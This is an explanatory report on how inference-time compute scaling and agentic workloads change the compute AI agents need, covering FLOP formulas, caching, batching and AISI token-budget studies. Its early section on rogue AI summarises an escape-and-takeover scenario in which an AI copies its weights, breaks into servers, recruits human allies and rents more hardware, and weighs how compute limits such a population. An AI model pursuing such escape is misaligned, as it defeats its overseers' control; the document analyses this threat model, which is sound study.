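# Whether inference-time compute scaling makes capable AI agents far more compute-hungry

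## What does it mean for an AI agent to need more compute?

Inference-time compute is the computation an AI model uses each time someone runs it, as distinct from the computation used to train it. For years, developers improved their systems mainly by training larger models on more text. Since 2024, they have also improved them by having trained models run longer on each task. Many models now run as agents, which means the model takes an action with a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task or gives up.

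An agent can process thousands of times as much text for one request as a chatbot does. This may mean that capable agents need far bigger computers, and that an AI with only modest hardware could do little. But "needs more compute" can mean several things. A machine may be too small to load a model at all, or it may load the model easily but take a week to do a job that a data centre would finish in an hour.

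### Tokens, parameters and two formulas

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. This computation uses the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how input turns into output. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have a trillion or more.

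Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. The resulting numbers, often called the weights, are saved in a file. Inference means running the model with those weights, whether to answer a question or to operate an agent.

Engineers count computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Two rules of thumb for language models go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs this forward pass and also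 a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. That adds up to 6N per token:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Many recent models route each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, the parameter count in both formulas should include only the active parameters, the ones a given token uses. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts parameters this way for inference.

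An invented but realistic model has 1 trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training it takes 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running it takes 60 billion FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes 3 × 10¹³ FLOP. Training therefore takes as much compute as 90 billion such answers. By the two formulas, training a model of any size takes as much compute as running it over three times as many tokens as it saw in training.

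The rule for running a model, 2 × active parameters per token, leaves out the work of relating each new token to the earlier tokens in the context (the text the model has in view). This work grows as the context gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because their contexts were only 1,024 tokens long. In their standard design, the ratio of this extra work to the work the rule counts is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). At a width of 10,000, the extra work is less than 1% of the rule's figure for a context of 1,024 tokens and equals it at 120,000 tokens. Models with few active parameters reach that point at shorter contexts. Agents do work with contexts of that length, so for them the rule gives only a minimum.

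### Costly to train, cheap to run

Together, the formulas imply that training a model takes a great deal of compute and running it takes very little, as most writing on AI risk assumed until recently. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* reports that training a leading model commonly takes tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), while running one instance takes a few dozen. Once training ends, those GPUs can run many copies of the model.

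Estimates of how many copies could run depend on the assumptions, but they are always large. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumed that a human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. On those numbers, the compute used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei estimated millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

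This matters for fears about a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that no person or organisation controls. The weights are a file, and whoever copies it gets the full result of the training without paying for the training. If running the model is also cheap, an AI that escapes with its own weights has little else to acquire. In a scenario from the appendix to the Cold Takes essay, the AI breaks into enough servers to run a few copies, recruits some human allies, earns money, and has the allies rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people running a trading business.

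This story depends on low running costs. They make the first machine easy to find, and they let a copy earn more than it costs to run, which pays for more copies. The essay's larger point, that AIs of only human ability could win by outnumbering people, depends on them even more. If each copy cost a hundred times as much to run, there would be several million copies instead of several hundred million.

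### What changed with o1 and with agents

In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model trained through trial and reward to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows that o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose steadily with the compute used to think about each problem. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Making 64 attempts takes about 64 times the compute of one, and it raised the score by only nine percentage points. Still, it meant that a finished model could give better answers by using more compute each time it ran. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared adding training compute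 to sending an employee through more years of school, and adding inference compute to giving the employee more time for the job.

Agents increased token use much further. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models as agents on 500 real software problems. On average, each problem used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a one-step code-reasoning exercise and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Part of the gap is that repairing a software project is a bigger job than answering a question. But most of the extra tokens were input, because the agent passes its whole history to the model again at every step.

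Ord (2025) calculates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a model's ability comes from using 100 times more inference compute on each task, the same chips can take on only 1% as many tasks at once. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, found this reassuring about rogue AI because the world may not have enough chips to run enough copies for a rebellion when a superhuman AI first appears. Ord agreed, but did not expect the compute needed per task to stay high forever.

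Wiblin was talking about a large population of AIs. One copy on one machine is a different case.

### Four quantities that "compute" runs together

The memory needed to load a model depends on its total number of parameters, active or not, and on how many bytes store each one. Epoch AI calculates the memory needs of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters and downloadable weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up 500 GB. A machine must hold them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. The cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, takes up less memory, at about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, or 35 KB per token. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, and models that don't do this need more memory. When a company serves hundreds of users from one machine, their caches together take up a lot of memory, whereas a copy running alone stores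 only its own cache.

Compute per token is the formula's 2 × active parameters, plus the extra work for long contexts. It changes with the size of the model. Longer thinking raises it only by lengthening the context.

Compute per task is compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. This is the measure that reasoning models and agents have changed so far. It can vary widely even for the same task. Bai and colleagues found that token use differed by as much as thirtyfold between runs. Token counts also overstate agents' compute because of caching. According to *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cutting the token use of coding agents, caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens. It also reduces computation, because the model doesn't have to process the old text from scratch. The effect is large. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies'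 models, agents used about five times as many tokens as people did in August 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached text.

Compute per hour of running is compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model processes in an hour, and the hardware limits how high it can go. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a rate of this kind, for one working copy. If the model needs a hundred times more thinking for each job, a copy running at the same speed still uses the same compute per hour but gets a hundredth as much done.

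The hypothetical model above shows how the four differ. Suppose it is stored at 4 bits per parameter, has a cache like Kimi K2.6's, and runs on a machine just large enough to hold it. Suppose also that it writes 35 tokens per second there, the minimum that users expect in Epoch AI's calculation. It then answers the same question twice, once quickly and once with a hundred times as much thinking.

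| | Quick answer, 500 tokens | Long reasoning, 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights and cache | 500 GB | 502 GB |
| Compute per token | 60 billion FLOP | 60 billion FLOP, plus context work |
| Compute per task | 3 × 10¹³ FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, plus context work |
| Compute per hour of running | 7.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, plus context work |
| Time to finish | 14 seconds | 24 minutes |

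The long answer takes a hundred times as much compute as the quick one, but the same machine can produce both. Its owner would wait 24 minutes for the long answer, or somewhat longer in practice, because the model generates text more slowly as its context grows.

Spending more on hardware can shorten the wait, but not in proportion to the money. Each token in a chain of thought depends on the tokens before it, so a second machine cannot simply take over half the chain. A chip's rated FLOP per second is also a poor guide to how fast a model writes, because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory for each token, and with a single user this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that if a model uses all its parameters for every token, its writing speed grows only with about the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which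 the chip can fetch data, so doubling the speed would take roughly eight times the bandwidth.

Separate attempts at the same problem, like the 1,000 that OpenAI sampled from o1, are easier to speed up. A data centre can spread them over many machines. A small machine can run a few at a time, because they share some of the data fetched from memory.

More thinking per task therefore slows a small machine long before it makes the machine useless. Waiting longer doesn't solve a memory shortage, because 500 GB of weights will not fit into 400 GB of memory. Slowness can still make an agent fail, depending on the task. A program written for sale may be worth as much on Thursday as on Monday, but a break-in that takes a week gives the defenders a week to notice it. Ord treats fewer copies and slower copies as roughly the same loss, because both reduce the amount of human-equivalent work the chips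 do each day. By that measure, much depends on the AI's starting speed. Amodei's range is 10 to 100 times human speed. If an AI has to think a hundred times longer about everything, it still keeps pace with a person if it started at the top of that range, but works at a tenth of a person's speed if it started at the bottom.

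## Where does the compute go when an agent reasons and works?

A language model reads its input (prefill) and writes its output (decode), and these two steps strain different parts of a chip. Reasoning models write much more than a chatbot does, and agents read much more, so the same number of tokens can require very different amounts of work.

### Reading and writing

When a model reads, it has the whole input at once, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel, fetching each parameter from memory once and using it for many tokens. When the model writes, the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token.

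The hypothetical model described earlier has 1 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, and uses 30 billion of them for each token. To write one token for one user, the chip fetches 15 GB and does 60 billion operations, or 4 per byte. To read 2,000 tokens together, it may have to fetch nearly all 500 GB, because different tokens use different parameters, but it does 120 trillion operations, or 240 per byte. Nvidia's H20 chip can do 74 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, according to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026). Arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast this chip reads, while memory speed limits how fast it writes. About 95% of its arithmetic capacity is idle while it writes for a single user. In the measurements of *SARATHI* (2023), writing a token for a single user took up to 200 times as long as reading one.

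Companies narrow this gap by batching, or writing the next token for many users at once, so that each fetched parameter serves several of them. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) showed that batching greatly raises the number of tokens a chip can write per second but hardly changes how many it can read, because reading already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

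Batching doesn't help with attention, the step that relates each new token to the earlier text, because the chip has to fetch a separate cache for each user. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that memory speed limits this step however large the batch is. In one worked case from *Think Before You Grid-Search*, an H20 writing for 64 users at once uses 80% of its memory speed but only 12% of its arithmetic capacity. Arithmetic usually limits reading and memory usually limits writing, but according to *SPAD* (2025), very large batches push writing towards the arithmetic limit, and very short or very long inputs push reading towards the memory limit.

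### Thinking longer and trying again

A model generates a long chain of thought one token at a time, and almost all of the compute goes into writing those tokens. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning work spends a larger share of its time in this writing phase, where memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed.

How much a model thinks depends partly on a setting. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, as a coding agent on five software problems. Raising the thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest multiplied the cost by 3.6 to 6.5, depending on the problem. The agent solved four of the five at least 98% of the time, so extra thinking could do little to raise its success rate on those. But when the agent got only an unedited account of the fault in one of those four, its success rate rose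 from 47% at low effort to 99% at the two higher settings.

Parallel attempts are the other way to use more compute, as when OpenAI sampled o1 up to 1,000 times on each exam problem. Compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but the model needs to process the problem only once because the attempts can share that part of the cache. With a 10,000-token problem and 64 attempts of 5,000 tokens each, the model processes 330,000 tokens instead of 960,000. The machine can also process the attempts as a batch, even if it has only one user. Choosing among the results is the hard part. A majority vote works for exam answers, which are short and easy to compare. Two working programs will rarely match line for line, so code needs tests or a scoring model.

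Agents often combine the two by submitting work to a test, reading what failed and trying again. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used this method to have 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions and wrote 140 million tokens to produce 100,000 lines of code. That is 1,400 tokens for each line of the final code, although a line is perhaps 10 or 15 tokens long. Nearly all the tokens went into reasoning, commands, tests and code that the agents later replaced.

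The tests run on ordinary processors and add nothing to inference compute, but they take time. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Tools took about 60% of the time between a user's request and the agent's final answer.

### Rereading the history

An agent sends the model its whole history again at every step, so the total input grows quickly. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context and each turn adds 2,000 from tool results and the model's own output. The model reads 10,000 tokens on the first turn, 12,000 on the second and 208,000 on the hundredth.

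- tokens read = 100 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 10.9 million
- new tokens = 10,000 + 100 × 2,000 = 210,000

Suppose an agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt, adds 2,000 tokens per turn and reprocesses its whole context each turn. The total number of input tokens it processes grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. After 200 turns the total would be 41.8 million, while the prompt and added text would come to only 410,000 tokens.

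With a cache, the model processes only the new tokens in full. Multiplying the 10.9 million tokens by 2 × active parameters therefore overstates the compute by a factor of 52, excluding attention. For the hypothetical model, this calculation gives 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the new tokens require only 1.3 × 10¹⁶.

Attention to the cached tokens lowers the factor. In a conventional model with a width of 10,000, attention over a 210,000-token context adds 1.75 times the work that the rule counts (210,000 ÷ (12 × 10,000)). The true total is 2.75 times the rule's figure for the new tokens, and the headline count is too high by a factor of 19.

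Newer designs need much less compute for attention. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model's compute per written token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. The model selects a small part of the earlier text to attend to, and many of its layers share that selection. With such a model, the factor in the example would stay above 40. DeepSeek also reduced the compute needed for reading. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

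Records of real use give factors of similar size. Zhu and colleagues logged sessions with 54.9 billion input tokens, of which 52.6 billion came from the cache, and 187 million output tokens. The models fully processed only about 2.5 billion of these tokens, so the total token count overstates the compute by a factor of about 22, leaving out the compute for attention. In Smékal's runs, 96.3% of the input came from the cache and output made up 2.7% of all tokens, so the same calculation gives a factor of about 16.

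Even those 2.5 billion tokens include a lot of repeated work. Only about a fifth of the uncached input was new. Most of the rest was old text that the provider had dropped from its cache and had to process again. Cache misses began when a session paused for more than five minutes, and after an hour's pause almost every step missed. People caused most of the long pauses. The cache supplied 97.5% of the input after a tool result but only 84.4% after a message from the user. An agent that never waits for a person, on a machine it has to itself, should reprocess less text.

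None of these factors can be used to correct a token count from somewhere else. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) covers general production traffic, in which most requests reused either almost none or almost all of their input. Published counts may also measure different things. Carlini reports 2 billion input tokens for the compiler and a bill of just under $20,000. At the list prices that Zhu and colleagues record for the model, 2 billion cached input tokens and 140 million output tokens would have cost about $4,500. The 2 billion tokens were therefore probably mostly new text, and the count probably excluded text reread from the cache.

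### What the cache costs

A cache saves arithmetic but takes up memory, and the amount it takes up depends heavily on the model. Kimi K2.6 uses 35 KB per token, so the agent's 210,000 tokens take up 7.4 GB. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that grows with the context, so that part would take up less than 0.2 GB for the same history. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token and would have needed about 82 GB, more than an 80 GB H100 chip can hold.

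Kimi K3 shows one way to get such savings. Of its 93 layers, 69 keep a record of fixed size however long the text is, and only 24 keep a cache that grows. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that a million tokens take up about 24 GiB with this design (a GiB is slightly more than a GB), about a hundredth of what they would need if every layer kept a full cache. That estimate uses assumed values for two of the model's dimensions, but *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) used the published configuration and got 22.9 GiB for the growing caches.

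The cache also slows writing, because the chip has to fetch it along with the parameters. If the chip fetches the hypothetical model's whole cache for every token, it moves 22.4 GB per token by the end of the 100 turns instead of 15 GB, and the model writes about a third more slowly. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex's writing speed fell by about a quarter, from 74 tokens per second at 12,000 tokens of context to 55 at 185,000, though differences in server load and model version may explain part of the drop.

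When a company serves many agents, caching and batching use the same memory, so the larger the agents' caches grow, the fewer agents fit into one batch. In the coding sessions studied in *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026), caches grew throughout, and the median session lasted 36 minutes. When memory runs out, the server has to drop one agent's cache and later rebuild it or load it back from slower storage. Tiwari and colleagues wrote software that predicts how soon an agent will need its cache again, based on the tool the agent is using. The software cut the number of dropped caches by a factor of 2 to 2.6, and sessions finished up to 3.5 times sooner. Much of the compute that agents use on shared servers thus depends on how well the operator manages memory.

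### Summaries and teams

A long job eventually outgrows the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Many agents then replace the history with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Zhu and colleagues found compaction in about 10% of sessions, where it happened 3.7 times on average. Carlini had his agents keep notes in files instead. Every session began with an empty context, and the agents spent a lot of their time working out where the project stood.

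Dividing the job among several agents also keeps contexts short. The table applies both methods to the same 100 turns of work. In the second row, the agent writes a 10,000-token summary halfway through. In the third, five agents do 20 turns each and never need to communicate.

| | Tokens read | New tokens | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 100 turns | 10.9 million | 210,000 | 210,000 |
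| One agent, summary after 50 turns | 6.0 million | 230,000 | 120,000 |
| Five agents, 20 turns each | 2.9 million | 250,000 | 50,000 |

The headline count falls by almost three quarters from the first row to the last, but the number of new tokens rises by a fifth. The real savings are in attention and memory, because the contexts are shorter.

Agents in real teams have to communicate, and a team usually takes on more work than one agent would. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and hands parts of it to sub-agents. The team beat a single agent by 90% on the company's internal test. Single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams used about 15 times as many as a chat. Some of those tokens were wasted, because early versions launched 50 sub-agents for simple questions and sub-agents with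 vague instructions repeated each other's searches.

Such overhead grows with team size. In experiments with up to nine agents, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that communication grew faster than the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents to a software project at first lowered the number of tokens each agent used, then raised it. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), however, single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is loose, but shorter contexts in the teams would produce such a gap, as in the table.

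Teams of agents also need work that can be divided. Carlini's 16 agents made good progress while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an established compiler, which left each agent a different set of files to debug.

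### Do runs that use more tokens succeed more often?

Bai and colleagues could test this because they ran each of 500 problems four times with each model. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check the repair. The eight models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, and all used the same agent software, OpenHands. For Sonnet 4.5, which the team examined more closely, cached rereading made up the largest share of both tokens and dollars in every phase, from setup to the final summary.

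Runs of the same problem differed by up to thirtyfold, but on average the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the agents reopened and re-edited the same files far more often, which suggests that many of them were repeating work without making progress.

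The models also differed in token use for reasons other than problem difficulty. Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest success rate, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well with few. All eight models failed on the same 100 problems, and all eight solved another 230. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens per problem on the shared failures than on the shared successes. For the two GPT models, the difference was less than half a million. An agent that can't detect when it is stuck will keep using tokens, so its token count is then a poor measure of how much compute the task required.

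These results don't show that a larger token budget is useless, because Bai and colleagues didn't assign budgets. The agents decided when to stop, and runs that go badly tend to become long. Anthropic, by contrast, found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Each extra page an agent reads there is another chance to find the answer, whereas repeated edits to the same file may only undo earlier ones. A fair test of whether more compute helps has to set the budget in advance.

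Smékal varied one cause of token use, the task description. Across 2,700 runs, cutting a full specification down to a short statement of what the user wants raised the cost by about 30%, with no clear effect on success. The size of the increase is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 5% to 59% and a 95% interval that just includes zero. On individual problems, the increase ranged from 13% to 115%. The costs of repeated runs with identical instructions typically differed from their average by a factor of about 1.3, and no version of the description made them more predictable.

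## How much compute does a task take today?

Researchers can measure how much compute a task needs by giving an agent a fixed token budget and recording how often it succeeds within that budget. A single long run also gives the result for every smaller budget, because researchers can note the token count at which the agent first succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published three studies of this kind between March and July 2026. Its budgets count all input and output tokens, including cached text that the agent rereads.

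### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

In their June study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) collected results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The results on the five main benchmarks cover six of the models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5. These benchmarks are TerminalBench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems), HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

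The other two tests cover hacking, and their results come from AISI's earlier work. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must get past a system's security to find a hidden piece of text. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

On the main tests, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five, it learned after each answer whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and in the other five it received no feedback. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Software summarised the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens and ended the attempt if the agent kept submitting the same answer. On the hacking tests, each model made five attempts per task, all with feedback.

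The table compares scores at the largest budget testers usually allow with scores at the study's limit. All scores are averaged over models and both kinds of attempt. The last column shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
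| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, the score rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget was just 37% larger and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the usual budget added almost nothing. Testers already allow generous budgets on both, and agents get most of the benefit below those limits. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July study, reports that performance on the two software tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are uncertain because both have a spread of 10 or 11 points, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

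McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, the score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. By that measure, all six models flattened on HealthBench before 16,000 tokens. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two had flattened, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, at a high one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early and the newer ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

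A flat curve may also reflect how the agent works. On every main test except TerminalBench, at least 92% of the attempts without feedback ended because the agent was repeating an answer while it still had tokens left. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent program throughout and regard their results as a lower bound on what extra compute can do.

### Hacking tasks and the price of a success

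AISI had first seen the effect in hacking tasks. In March 2026, its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests run with the security company Irregular. Models released from November 2025 on could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

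The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5 percentage points per doubling. At the same rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

These runs are cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At $60, 50 million tokens would cost only $1.20 per million, which suggests that most of the tokens came from the cache. Irregular limited its agents to 1,000 steps instead. Its average cost ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and was near $100 on a few.

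Irregular proposes judging agents by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard challenges, this figure fell at first as the token budget grew, because very short runs almost never succeed. It then rose because the extra tokens went to agents that had already made a fatal mistake or taken a hopeless path. In AISI's example, if every run used its whole budget, one success would take 40 million tokens at the small budget and 167 million at the large one. Many short attempts would then use fewer tokens per success than long ones, except on tasks that no short attempt can finish.

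AISI estimates that The Last Ones, one such task, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

### How tokens grow with human working time

In July, AISI compared token use with the time a skilled person needs for the same task. It used 78 capture-the-flag challenges and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, regardless of the model. The software runs came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the capture-the-flag runs from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

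In both sets, the token count followed a power law:

- fewest tokens ≈ c × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If time is in hours, c is the number of tokens for a one-hour task. A task that takes a person 60 times as long needs 60 times as many tokens if b = 1, but about 18 times as many (60^0.7) if b = 0.7. If b is below 1, long tasks use fewer tokens per human hour than short ones. AISI estimates that an hour's work takes millions of tokens. The table assumes that c is 2 million and applies both exponents.

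| Human time | Tokens if b = 0.7 | Tokens if b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 110,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 hour | 2 million | 2 million |
| 8 hours | 8.6 million | 16 million |
| 20 hours | 16 million | 40 million |
| 40 hours | 26 million | 80 million |

The Last Ones, at 20 hours and at least 30 million tokens, fits this range. AISI's round figures don't fit it as well: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Going from thousands to millions for 60 times the work would require an exponent of about 1.7. Even if an hour's task took 9 million tokens, the fitted curve would put a 40-hour week at no more than 360 million. Agents can certainly use billions of tokens on a long job, but the fit suggests that the most token-efficient successful run on a week's work needs far fewer.

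*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the context window limits how much of their history agents can reread. Once the history reaches that limit, total tokens grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Without the limit, one might expect rereading to bring the exponent closer to 2.

The analysis leaves out tasks that no agent solved. Many of those are probably long and need a lot of compute, so the true exponent could be higher. The analysis also uses only the luckiest or most efficient run on each task, and a typical run takes more compute. AISI reports wide variation around the trend and has tested it only on software and hacking tasks.

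In Bai and colleagues' study of 500 software problems, experts' estimates of repair time predicted token use only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would be a perfect match). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A weaker link is expected here because these problems cover a much narrower range of lengths than AISI's, and the averages include failed runs. Human time is a fair guide to whether a task needs a hundred thousand tokens or ten million, but a poor guide to which of two similar repairs will use more tokens.

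*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) extends the comparison to office-style work by testing agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer. They needed 301 to 450 steps on 19% of the tasks that humans find easy and 43% of those that humans find hard. But agents struggled with 44% of the easy tasks, often because they had trouble reading the screen or using the controls. In this kind of work, an agent may be unable to do a task that takes a person little time, for reasons that extra tokens don't fix.

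An agent needs more tokens to succeed reliably than its most efficient successful run uses. AISI also estimated the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that length from about 2 hours to 14. Tasks seven times as long therefore took 20 times the budget, which means the budget grew roughly as task length to the power of 1.5. For another recent model, the length rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, an exponent of about 1.7. Each exponent rests on two points, and a budget is only an upper limit on the tokens an agent uses. Still, the results suggest that the budget for reliable success must grow faster than the length of the task. At an exponent of 1.5, a 40-hour hacking task would need a budget of roughly 250 million tokens.

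### Projects that take people weeks

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped to develop, is one of the few benchmarks that contain tasks longer than a day or two. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original as often as it likes, read the documentation and check its own version against a set of tests. About a third of the tests stay hidden until the end, so memorising the expected outputs doesn't work.

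Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that would make the agent 6 to 49 times as fast as a person, at a cost of 37 cents to $3.14 for each hour of human work it replaced. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked without help for 19 days and cost $2,600.

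Most attempts in the original study had a budget of 1 billion tokens. AISI notes that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. By contrast, many other coding benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Even with these budgets, agents produced at least one perfect version of only 17 of the 25 programs, though they came within 1% on four more (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*). They did worst on ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. Epoch AI warns that the models may have seen the programs' source code in training, because it is open-source. But memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results, because agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some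 they had apparently memorised.

### From tokens to FLOP and dollars

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so outsiders can't convert these token counts into exact amounts of compute. The hypothetical model described earlier, which uses 60 billion FLOP per token, gives a rough estimate. The last column assumes that 95% of the tokens come from the cache, about the same share as in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged. Both columns leave out the compute used for attention, which would raise the totals.

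| Task | Tokens | FLOP without a cache | FLOP with 95% cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of human work | 2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| The Last Ones | 30 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| A MirrorCode run at the original limit | 1 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

A 500-token chat answer from the same model takes 3 × 10¹³ FLOP. An hour's task therefore takes 200 to 4,000 times as much compute as one answer, and the billion-token run takes 100,000 to 2 million times as much.

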